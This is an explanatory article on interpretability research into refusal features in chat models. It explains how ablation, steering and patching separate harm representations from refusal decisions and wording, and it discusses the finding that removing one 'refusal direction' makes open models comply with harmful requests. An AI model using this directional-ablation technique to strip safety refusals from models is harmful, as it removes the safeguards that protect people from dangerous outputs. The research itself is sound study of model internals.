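# Do Interpretability Features for Refusal Encode the Decision or Its Downstream Effects?

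## What a refusal feature is and what it might encode

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside such models, have found many internal signals that are strong when a model refuses and weak when it complies. Such a signal is called a refusal feature.

A refusal feature might cause the refusal, result from it, or merely correlate with it. Observing when the feature is active cannot distinguish these possibilities, because harmful requests, refusals, and opening apologies ordinarily occur together.

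Removing a feature and reading the model's output can show that the feature affects refusal, but may not show what it represents. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one signal from the internal activity of 13 open chat models, and refusal rates fell. They call this signal the "refusal direction", but describe the name as functional and allow that the signal could represent "harm" or "danger". The output may be the same whether the removal stops the model from detecting danger or only stops it from refusing.

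### From request to answer

The chat models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, between 18 and 80 of them in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, one layer does this:

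$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from positions 1 to $i$. The second comes from a small neural network, the MLP, that works on one position at a time. A word therefore holds no information about the words after it, but the last word of a request can hold information about the whole request.

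After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to get the next. Once "I'm sorry" is in the text, every later position can attend to those words, so a feature that is active from then on may only be a response to the apology. Much of the research therefore looks at the moment before the answer begins.

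At that moment the model is processing a few tokens that the user never typed. Chat software wraps each request in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn starts. The markers between the end of the request and the start of the answer are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, but attention carries information from the request into them, and the model computes the first word of the answer from the last of them. They also seem to contribute to refusal, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that three chat models refused fewer harmful requests when the template left these tokens out.

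### Two ways of finding a feature

The simpler method is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

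The result $\hat{r}$ is a direction, a vector of length one, and the dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures how strongly it is present in an activation $x$. Arditi and colleagues computed such averages from 128 prompts of each kind. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used the same method with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in how dangerous they are, but also in whether the model is about to refuse, whether its answer starts with "I", and very likely in subject. Subtraction cannot separate these differences. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a case in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, using questions it declines because it lacks the information to answer. The difference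 of means included the topic of the questions and how current their subject matter was. A probe (a classifier trained on the same activations) gave a different direction, which mainly reflected the tone and opening words of the refusals.

The other method does not start from refusals at all. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set it up for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet as follows. An encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

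$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. The three autoencoders in that work had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features could therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, including a component of refusal.

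Sparse features have no names, so people or another language model look at the texts on which a feature is active and propose a label. Templeton and colleagues treat such a label as two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the concept is present in the text whenever the feature is active, and the second is that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the label implies. The first can be true without the second, and a feature's best examples can support the label "refusal" only in the first sense, at most.

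### Four things the feature might encode

Zhao and colleagues give "how to kill the lights in my room?" as an example of a harmless instruction that sounds violent. Suppose an over-cautious model answers it with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a researcher finds a feature that activates strongly on the last token before this answer.

The feature may be a harm representation, the model's internal signal that the request is dangerous. It would then be just as strong if the model misread the request as violent but answered it anyway. This signal may depend more on the word "kill" than on the meaning of the sentence. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding a single harm-laden word to the end of a harmless prompt is enough to make a model refuse it, whether or not the word is relevant to the prompt's request.

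The feature may instead encode the decision to refuse. It would then be strong because the model is going to decline, and just as strong if the model classified the question about the lights as harmless but still declined.

A third possibility is that the feature encodes the wording of a refusal. It may raise the probability that the model opens with "I'm sorry" rather than "As an AI" or "Unfortunately". Such a feature could well be active on "I'm sorry to hear that your lights are stuck on", followed by useful advice. The direction that the probe found in Qwen3-1.7B looks like an example. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* passed the direction through the model's own output step and found that the ten tokens it favoured most were all variants of "as". The next was "there", the second most common opening of that model's refusals. The model refused because it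 didn't know the answer, not out of caution, so the finding doesn't show that safety refusals work the same way.

Finally, the feature may be a by-product. Refusals are short, and some part of the network might encode that a short answer is coming. That signal would be present in every refusal of the question about the lights, but removing it would change neither the refusal nor its wording.

In the simplest causal chain, recognizing harm leads to the decision to refuse, which leads to the wording of the refusal, and any step can also have by-products. "Upstream" and "downstream" mean earlier and later in this chain. Later steps usually occur in later layers, but not always. A single feature may not encode exactly one step, and a direction computed as a difference of means is especially likely to mix several.

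### What counts as a refusal decision

The decision is the hardest of the four to define. This reference uses its own working definition, in which a refusal decision is an internal state that determines whether the model refuses, and that can vary while the harmfulness of the request and the wording of the refusal stay fixed. The definition is causal, so changing the state has to change the outcome. The state should differ when a model refuses one of two equally harmful requests and answers the other, but it should be the same when the model refuses the same request once with "I'm sorry" and once with "As an AI".

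The literature often uses "decision" more loosely, to refer to a position in the text. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the residual stream at the token just before the answer as the model's decision state. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also uses the term decision token, and estimates that the activity there spreads over roughly 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. That position is a sensible place to look, but the vector there also carries information about the request and the next word, so a feature read from it could still have any of the four contents.

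A model may well contain no separate decision to refuse. Many small contributions across layers could turn a representation of harm into a higher probability for "I'm sorry" without passing through any single intermediate state. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a single-author preprint on small models, Kwon (2026) could predict refusal from whole activation vectors but found no single direction that controlled it, except in SmolLM2. Generating text one token at a time complicates the question further, because a model can begin to refuse and then not follow through.

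### How researchers score a refusal

All of this depends on identifying which answers are refusals, and the usual method is crude. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". Other lists are broader. The one in *SLDR* (2026), a paper on defending models against malicious fine-tuning, includes "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to", any of which can appear in a helpful reply. *sudoLLM* (2025) dropped phrase matching for this reason, giving the example of a medical answer that opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice.

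The alternative is to have a second model read the answer, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions. Joad and colleagues compared this approach and phrase matching with human judgement on 450 answers to XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. On the 401 answers where three human readers agreed, a classifier called WildGuard matched their judgement 96.3% of the time, and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. Most of the other answers fell between refusing and complying. In one, the model was asked how to annihilate bed bugs. It wrote that as an AI it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information to help.

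Judges follow rules for classifying such cases, but the rules conflict between papers. The instructions reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) count an answer as a refusal if it redirects the user to legal alternatives. Those in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) do not count an answer as a refusal if it declines the core request but still provides alternatives that address it. The same reply could therefore count toward the refusal rate in the first paper but not in the second. A judge may also refuse to assess the material, so *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used a phrase list followed by human review.

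Some papers also use a harm classifier to check whether the answer contains anything dangerous. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 for this and show cases where its results differ from those of the phrase list. One answer opened with a stock refusal and then gave the harmful outline anyway. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, the model agreed to help but explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. A harm classifier is of little use on the question about the lights, since refusing and answering are both safe.

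The cheapest score needs no answer at all. Arditi and colleagues list for each model family the tokens $\mathcal{R}$ that typically begin its refusals ("I" for Gemma, "I" and "As" for Qwen), add up the probabilities $p_t$ that the model gives them as its first word, and take the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

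They used it to filter prompts and to compare candidate directions quickly. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used only the probability of "I" to decide which sparse features to keep.

Phrase lists and first-token scores both measure wording, so they track the decision to refuse only as long as the model refuses in its usual words. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found a sign of this in a Gemma base model, which had not yet been trained to converse and so had no stock refusals. Phrase matching found refusals in 0.4% of its answers to XSTest, while a harm judge, LlamaGuard-3, found them in 3.2%. On the fine-tuned versions, however, the harm judge usually gave the lower figure.

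An error of about ten percent may be tolerable for ordinary answers. Experiments that remove a feature are different, because the removal can change the wording. Suppose the feature behind the answer about the lights encodes only the apology. Without it, the model might write, "Violence is never the answer. Please talk to someone you trust." The user still has no help with the lights. But the answer contains none of the listed phrases, and the probability of "I" as the first word has dropped, so by both scores the model has stopped refusing. A researcher who trusted these scores would wrongly conclude that the feature encoded the decision to refuse.

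## How ablation, steering and layer comparison tell causes from effects

A researcher can avoid that mistake by changing the feature and then measuring more than the refusal. Observation alone is not enough. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued a lot of information that classifiers could read from model activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its mere presence. Correlation is also an imperfect guide to which features to change. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several steering methods and tasks, and found that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour did not give the best control over it.

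### Four ways to intervene

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation whatever lies along a chosen direction. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction, with length one, and $x$ is the activation, then

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

In two dimensions, if $x = (2, 1)$ and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is 2, so the ablation subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $\hat{r}$ is zero. The component of $x$ at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every token position, before attention and before the MLP in every layer, so that no part of the model could use the direction. If the model then stops refusing, the direction was necessary for refusal on those prompts.

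Zeroing a sparse autoencoder feature is more selective. The researcher sets one feature's activity to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation. The rebuilt activation also lacks everything the autoencoder failed to capture, so comparing it with the original would confuse two changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deal with this in one experiment by using the full reconstruction as the baseline, and in another by adding the missing part back. In the second case the whole operation reduces to

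$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activity and $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ its direction. This removes only what feature $i$ contributed. Directional ablation along the same vector would also remove what other features happen to contribute there. Like directional ablation, zeroing tests necessity.

Steering adds a vector instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is added. Arditi and colleagues added their difference-of-means vector at full size ($\alpha = 1$), at all token positions but only in the layer they had taken it from. If a harmless prompt then produces a refusal, adding the vector was sufficient for refusal, though ordinary refusals might still come about in some other way.

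Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For a source prompt and a destination prompt, at layer $l$ and position $i$,

$$x_i^{(l)}(\text{destination}) \leftarrow x_i^{(l)}(\text{source})$$

Suppose the over-cautious model refuses "how to kill the lights in my room?" but answers "how to dim the lights in my room?" Activation patching copies activations from one run into the other. Copying from the refused run into the answered one shows which activations are sufficient to cause a refusal, and copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations because the researcher chooses what differs between the two prompts. The method only detects parts of the model that respond to this difference. A feature that recognises questions about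 lights would be equally strong in both runs, so patching it would have no effect.

Patching establishes that some content transfers between runs, but a whole activation vector carries the harm representation, the decision and the wording together. A narrower patch exchanges only the part along one direction:

$$x' = x_{\text{dest}} + \big(\hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{source}} - \hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{dest}}\big)\,\hat{r}$$

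### A toy model with four features

An invented model shows how far these tests go. It receives 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and has four features:

- Harm, $h$, is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones.
- The decision, $d$, copies $h$.
- The wording signal, $w$, copies $d$. The answer opens with a stock refusal phrase when $w$ exceeds 0.5.
- The by-product, $s$, also copies $d$, but nothing in the model reads it.

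The researcher asks the model in a separate question whether the request is harmful, and the model answers "yes" when $h$ exceeds 0.5. Without intervention, all four features predict refusal with 100% accuracy. The table shows the results of changing them one at a time.

| Intervention | Prompts | $h$ | $d$ | $w$ | $s$ | Stock refusals | "Yes, harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
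| Zero $h$ | 100 harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero $d$ | 100 harmful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Zero $w$ | 100 harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Zero $s$ | 100 harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| None | 100 harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to $h$ | 100 harmless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Add 1 to $d$ | 100 harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The refusal count can only tell the by-product apart from the other features. Zeroing $h$, $d$ or $w$ brings the count to 0, so a researcher who measured only refusals could call any of them "the refusal feature". Asking the model whether the prompts are harmful separates $h$ from $d$ and $w$. Without $h$, the model recognises none of the harmful prompts as harmful, whereas without $d$ it recognises all of them but still doesn't refuse. On harmless prompts, adding to either $h$ or $d$ causes 100 refusals, but only adding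 to $h$ makes the model call the prompts harmful.

The decision and the wording signal still look the same if the researcher only checks answers against the phrase list. Measuring the features distinguishes them, because zeroing $d$ makes $w$ fall to 0, but zeroing $w$ leaves $d$ at 1. Reading the answers more carefully could also help, because if the substance of the answer depends on $d$, a model without $w$ still withholds help, but in words that are not on the list.

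The toy model's verdict on harm depends only on $h$, but a real model's verdict might also depend on $d$. A real model steered towards refusal might also refuse to answer the question about harm.

If the model also has a backup, $d'$, that copies $h$, and $w$ equals the larger of $d$ and $d'$, then zeroing $d$ alone doesn't change the output. $w$ is still 1, and the model still refuses all 100 harmful prompts and calls them harmful. Refusals stop only when the researcher zeroes $d$ and $d'$ together. By the ablation test, $d$ therefore looks like a by-product, just as $s$ does. Steering still distinguishes $d$ from $s$, because adding 1 to $d$ on a harmless prompt causes a refusal and adding 1 to $s$ does not.

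Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate. Either input is enough, so removing one has no effect but adding one does. If $w$ instead needed both $d$ and a second feature, as in an AND gate, removing either would stop refusals, but adding only one would not start them. A null result from ablation or steering is therefore weak evidence against a causal role until the other test is also null.

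Backups in real networks tend to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution. If $d'$ were that strong, zeroing $d$ would lower $w$ from 1 to 0.7, which is still above 0.5. Counting refusals with a phrase list would therefore still give 100 and miss the change. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a continuous measure, such as the difference between two tokens' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities).

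### Comparing layers

Suppose the toy model now has 30 layers. Layer 10 writes $h$ into the residual stream, layer 15 reads $h$ and writes $d$, and layer 20 reads $d$ and writes $w$. The output step reads $w$ after the last layer. Layers add to the stream without erasing anything, so each feature stays there once written. No backup mechanism compensates for a removed feature. The next table shows how many of the 100 harmful prompts the model refuses when a researcher removes one feature from the stream at the start of a single layer.

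| Where the removal happens | Remove $h$ | Remove $d$ | Remove $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of layer 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start of layer 13 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Start of layer 18 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Start of layer 23 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing $h$ at layer 8 has no effect because $h$ is not there yet. Removing it at layer 13 stops the refusal because layer 15 then has no $h$ to copy. Removing it at layer 18 doesn't stop the refusal because $d$ is already in the residual stream. A full sweep would show that changing $h$ affects refusal from the start of layer 11 to the start of layer 15, changing $d$ affects it from 16 to 20, and changing $w$ affects it from 21 onwards. The end of each interval marks where the model has finished using that feature to produce the refusal, and the order of the intervals is the order of causes.

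Ablation at every layer always includes the layers that matter, so it gives the same result for all three features (last row) and cannot show which layers those are. If the model uses the same direction for harm in the middle layers and for wording near the end, it can also remove both.

A direction that is present in many layers may also be a single signal that stays in the residual stream. In the toy model, $h$ is still 1 at layer 30 even though nothing after layer 15 uses it for refusal. The post *interpreting GPT* explains that each layer of a transformer adds to its input, which tends to keep the layers in the same coordinates. Finding similar directions in layers 12 to 30 therefore does not count as nineteen separate discoveries of the feature. To see which layer contributes to it, a researcher can measure the change from one layer to the next, $\hat{r} \cdot x^{(l+1)} - \hat{r} \cdot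 x^{(l)}$. For $h$ in the toy model, this change is zero except at layer 10.

The other way to compare layers is to ablate one feature and measure the features in later layers. Removing $h$ at layer 13 reduces both $d$ and $w$ to 0. Removing $d$ at layer 18 reduces $w$ to 0 but leaves $h$ at 1. A later feature that falls is downstream of the ablated one, but it may be a by-product, as $s$ is. Restoring the later feature tests whether it carries the ablated feature's effect.

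Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used such a test on a task unrelated to refusal, in which seven open models had to name the emotion in a short text. They ablated a group of emotion features $X$ in one layer, then repeated the ablation while holding a later group $M$ at its original value, and calculated how much of the lost signal came back:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

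$L$ is the logit of the correct emotion, measured without any intervention ($L_{\text{original}}$), with $X$ ablated ($L_{\text{ablated}}$), and with $X$ ablated but $M$ held at its original value ($L_{\text{restored}}$). $R = 1$ means that restoring $M$ fully reverses the ablation's effect on $L$, and $R = 0$ means that it reverses none of it. Across models, $R$ ranged from 73% to 105% for fear and from 51% to 75% for disgust. In the toy model, with $w$ as the measured output, ablating $h$ and restoring $d$ gives $R = 1$, while restoring the by-product instead gives $R = 0$, even though the ablation lowered the by-product as much as $d$.

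Their layer sweep shows that the effects of ablation can be hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the emotion features in the earliest layers that had them changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while ablating them in the final layers changed up to about 80%. This could mean that the model determines the emotion late, or that features near the output simply raise the probability of the word "fear". Removing such features would have a large effect wherever the model had determined the emotion. In a refusal experiment, a large effect in the last layers would likewise not show whether the features encode the decision to refuse or the wording of the refusal.

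Layer order also stops matching causal order once the model starts answering. If the late layers produce the word "sorry", that word enters the model at the first layer as a new token. A feature in layer 5 at that token's position is downstream of a feature in layer 25 at the previous position.

### Reading a direction as words

The logit lens is a quick test for wording. It applies the model's final step, the conversion into token probabilities, to an earlier layer, which, in the notation of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), gives token $X$ the probability

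$$P^{(l)}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(l)})\big)_X$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the method, applied it to GPT-2. The guesses in the early layers were often nonsense or merely the right part of speech, and they became gradually more like the final prediction, often coming close to it well before the last layer.

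A researcher can also multiply the matrix by a single direction and rank the tokens by their scores in $W_U\hat{r}$. For the toy model's $w$, words such as "sorry" and "cannot" would rank highest. The ten variants of "as" for the Qwen3-1.7B probe direction were found this way. If a direction strongly promotes the opening words of refusals and little else, it probably encodes wording.

The reverse inference fails because a direction whose top tokens are unrelated to refusal could still represent harm, a decision or a by-product. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. It adds that later layers may overwrite a leading token and may rely on information that never appears as one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gives an example of overwriting in which a 28-layer model had instructions not to produce a particular word. In runs where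 it avoided the word, the word's probability rose until around layer 25 and then fell, so the lens would have been misleading at that layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two newer versions of the lens that correct for the remaining layers. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, and the J-lens uses the average effect of a change at a given layer on the top layer.

The lens also helps explain why some features steer better than others. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave sparse features in Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is high when a feature is active on text that matches its top tokens under the lens, and the output score is high when changing the feature makes the model produce those tokens. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when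 they seemed relevant to the topic. Choosing a refusal feature by how well it steers may therefore favour wording signals, because these affect the output most directly.

A feature can be important without promoting any fixed set of words. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to a piece of information, such as a city's country, from features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Of 239 features associated with operations, 159 showed no pattern that their method could classify. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects and only three pushed the output in one consistent direction. This is probably because a copying feature has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A decision to refuse may be similar, since it can lead to "I'm sorry" on one prompt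 and "As an AI" on another, and the lens could then miss it altogether.

### Controls

Any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes, so the standard control repeats the intervention with a random direction to see whether the effect depends on the direction chosen. This comparison is fair for steering, because both vectors have the same length, but it can be very weak for ablation, which removes only the activation's component along the direction. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the component of an activation $x$ along a random direction is typically about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{n}$, which for $n = 4096$ is 1.6% of the activation's length. Removing so little would rarely change the output, so an ablation can easily have a larger effect than the control without being specific to refusal. Subtracting the same amount along both directions is a stricter test.

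For sparse features, the better comparison is with other features that are equally active. Hoang and colleagues made this comparison in the small model Gemma-2-2B for features they associated with operations. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to find the triggers among other words and give the right label. One autoencoder had nine features that were active on nearly all of these prompts. Zeroing them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When the researchers instead zeroed 20 other sets of nine features, chosen to be active about as often and about as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6%, so most of the 82-point drop is specific to the original nine.

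The controls matter more when effects are small. With a different autoencoder, zeroing five features associated with copying lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, while zeroing the matched sets lowered it by 1.7. Without the controls, a researcher would have attributed the whole loss to those five features. Across four tasks and three autoencoders, zeroing the chosen features always reduced performance more than zeroing the matched ones. This shows that each set matters as a whole, but some features in it may not. Refusal experiments can use the same kind of controls, but the study provides no evidence about refusal because it covers one layer of one model and includes no refusals.

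Setting a feature to zero can also give a model activations it would not normally have. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and consider the average over a dataset a slightly better replacement. Suppose a direction's dot product averages 12 on harmful prompts and 8 on harmless ones. Ablation sets it to 0, which is twice as far from the harmless average as the harmful average was. Setting it to 8 would remove the difference between the two groups and disturb the model much less. The *reward-lens* library (2026), which is software for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), includes a warning that zeroing takes a model outside its normal range by construction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, suspect that some ways of corrupting a run can make interpretability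 claims unreliable for the same reason, though they call their evidence tentative.

Ablation or steering can damage a model so badly that it writes gibberish, which a check for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" counts as compliance. First-token scores can be wrong in the same way, because damage that spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary also lowers the probability of refusal tokens such as "I". Researchers therefore need to read some of the answers, test the model on unrelated tasks, or measure its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Shu and colleagues measured perplexity for two kinds of steering in Gemma-3-12B-PT. Rescaling the chosen sparse features left it almost unchanged, at 11.15 against 11.19 before, while adding an emotion vector raised it to 16.52. Both methods improved emotion recognition, so the task score alone would not have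 revealed the damage.

### Six marks of a decision feature

The definition of a refusal decision and the behaviour of the toy model suggest six marks to look for in a real feature.

1. **It tracks the outcome at a fixed level of harm.** Among requests that the model represents as equally harmful, the feature is strong on those it refuses and weak on those it answers. The toy model's 200 prompts cannot test this, because every harmful prompt leads to a refusal.
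2. **It is shared across reasons for refusing.** A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because it lacks the information to answer. A harm representation should be strong only in the first case. A model could have a separate decision for each reason, though, so a feature without this mark might still be a decision of a narrower kind.
3. **It changes behaviour when changed.** Removing the feature makes the model help with requests it used to refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse requests it used to answer. The test has to look at the help itself, since stock phrases can disappear without it.
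4. **It leaves the judgement of harm alone.** After the intervention, the model still gives the same answer when a researcher asks whether the request is harmful.
5. **It does not depend on wording.** The feature is equally strong whether the refusal opens with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".
6. **It precedes the first refusal word.** The feature is already active at the post-instruction tokens, so it cannot be a response to an apology that the model has just written.

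The third test matters most because the by-product $s$ would pass all the others. It copies the decision exactly, and changing it affects nothing, including the judgement of harm. Observation cannot replace an intervention that changes the behaviour, however many prompts a researcher collects. But a real decision feature with a backup can seem to fail the third test if the researcher only removes it, so the test also includes adding the feature.

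## The single direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction after first looking for a more detailed account of refusal. A 2023 post, *Refusal mechanisms*, describes a search for the parts of Llama-2-7b-chat that produce refusals. The search found a small set of attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information between token positions. Patching these heads was enough to make the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi later described the opposite test, in which the team took a harmful prompt and either replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt or ablated the heads altogether. The model still refused, so the heads were sufficient but not necessary, as in an OR gate. Subtracting the heads' average "refusal signal" did suppress refusal, perhaps because other parts of the model write the same signal and the subtraction cancels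 their share too.

The team then switched from looking for individual heads to looking for a feature. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 post previewing the paper, they hypothesised that many kinds of harmful request all produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. Such a feature would be close to a refusal decision. If the hypothesis is right, removing the feature should prevent refusals and adding it should cause them. But as the toy model showed, removing or adding a representation of harm would have the same effects.

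### Choosing one direction out of many

The 13 open chat models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from public test sets such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means for every layer at every post-instruction token. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on identifying refusal directions, gives two reasons for using these tokens: their activations contain less of the request's content, and they reflect the model's preparation for its first word.

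The researchers then tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they had held back. They chose the direction whose ablation gave the lowest first-token refusal score on the harmful prompts, under three conditions:

- Adding the direction on harmless prompts had to bring their average refusal score above zero, which corresponds to a 50% probability of a refusal opening.
- Ablating the direction on harmless prompts had to leave the model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged. The limit was a KL divergence of 0.1, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
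- The direction had to come from the first 80% of the layers, or $l < 0.8L$ in a model with $L$ layers.

This method selects a direction for its effect rather than for how well it correlates with refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on how models handle encoded prompts, adopts this as a standard but acknowledges that its own probe does not yet meet it.

The 80% rule is meant to exclude directions that only affect wording. Arditi and colleagues wanted a higher-level feature, and they explain in their appendix that a direction close to the output could just be the one that produces the word "I". Ablating it would stop the model from writing the first word of its usual refusal, so the refusal score would fall even if everything that led up to the refusal were intact.

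But the rule restricts only where the direction comes from. The ablation still covers the last fifth of the layers, so it also suppresses the word "I" if the chosen direction overlaps with the output direction for that word.

The chosen layer also varies widely from model to model. In Llama-3 8B the direction came from layer 12 of 32, and in Llama-2 70B from layer 21 of 80. In Qwen 72B it came from layer 62 of 80, just below the cutoff of 64. A model may well have started selecting output words by that layer, so the argument that the direction is a higher-level feature is weaker for Qwen 72B than for the other two.

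### What removal and addition did

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction on harmless instructions from Alpaca made the models refuse requests they would normally answer.

The phrase list could give the same result if the model had declined in other words or written nonsense, so the researchers also calculated a safety score, the share of answers in which Llama Guard 2 finds no harmful content. The score fell from 97% to 15%. The classifier therefore flagged 85 of the 100 answers as unsafe, which would be unlikely if they were reworded refusals or gibberish.

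The safety score alone would not be enough either, because it counts incoherent answers as safe. With the direction removed, the classifier labeled at least 14 answers safe even though they contained no stock refusal phrase. Some may be refusals in unusual words, and others may be failed attempts to help or classifier errors.

Even the fall in both scores doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the direction only controls wording. If ablating it only stopped the model from opening with "I", the answer would have to begin differently, and that could change the rest of it.

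Other evidence makes this explanation unlikely. Arditi and colleagues checked whether removing the direction merely prevents a model from reciting stock refusals, and found that the model could still produce them. In one example from the 2024 post, the researchers added the direction to Gemma 7B and asked it to describe why gamification is important in education. The model replied that gamification is "not appropriate for educational purposes" and can be harmful. Its answer began with "Gamification" rather than "I", the usual first word of Gemma's refusals, so the direction must do more than promote that word. This is a single example, and the researchers picked it because it was fun.

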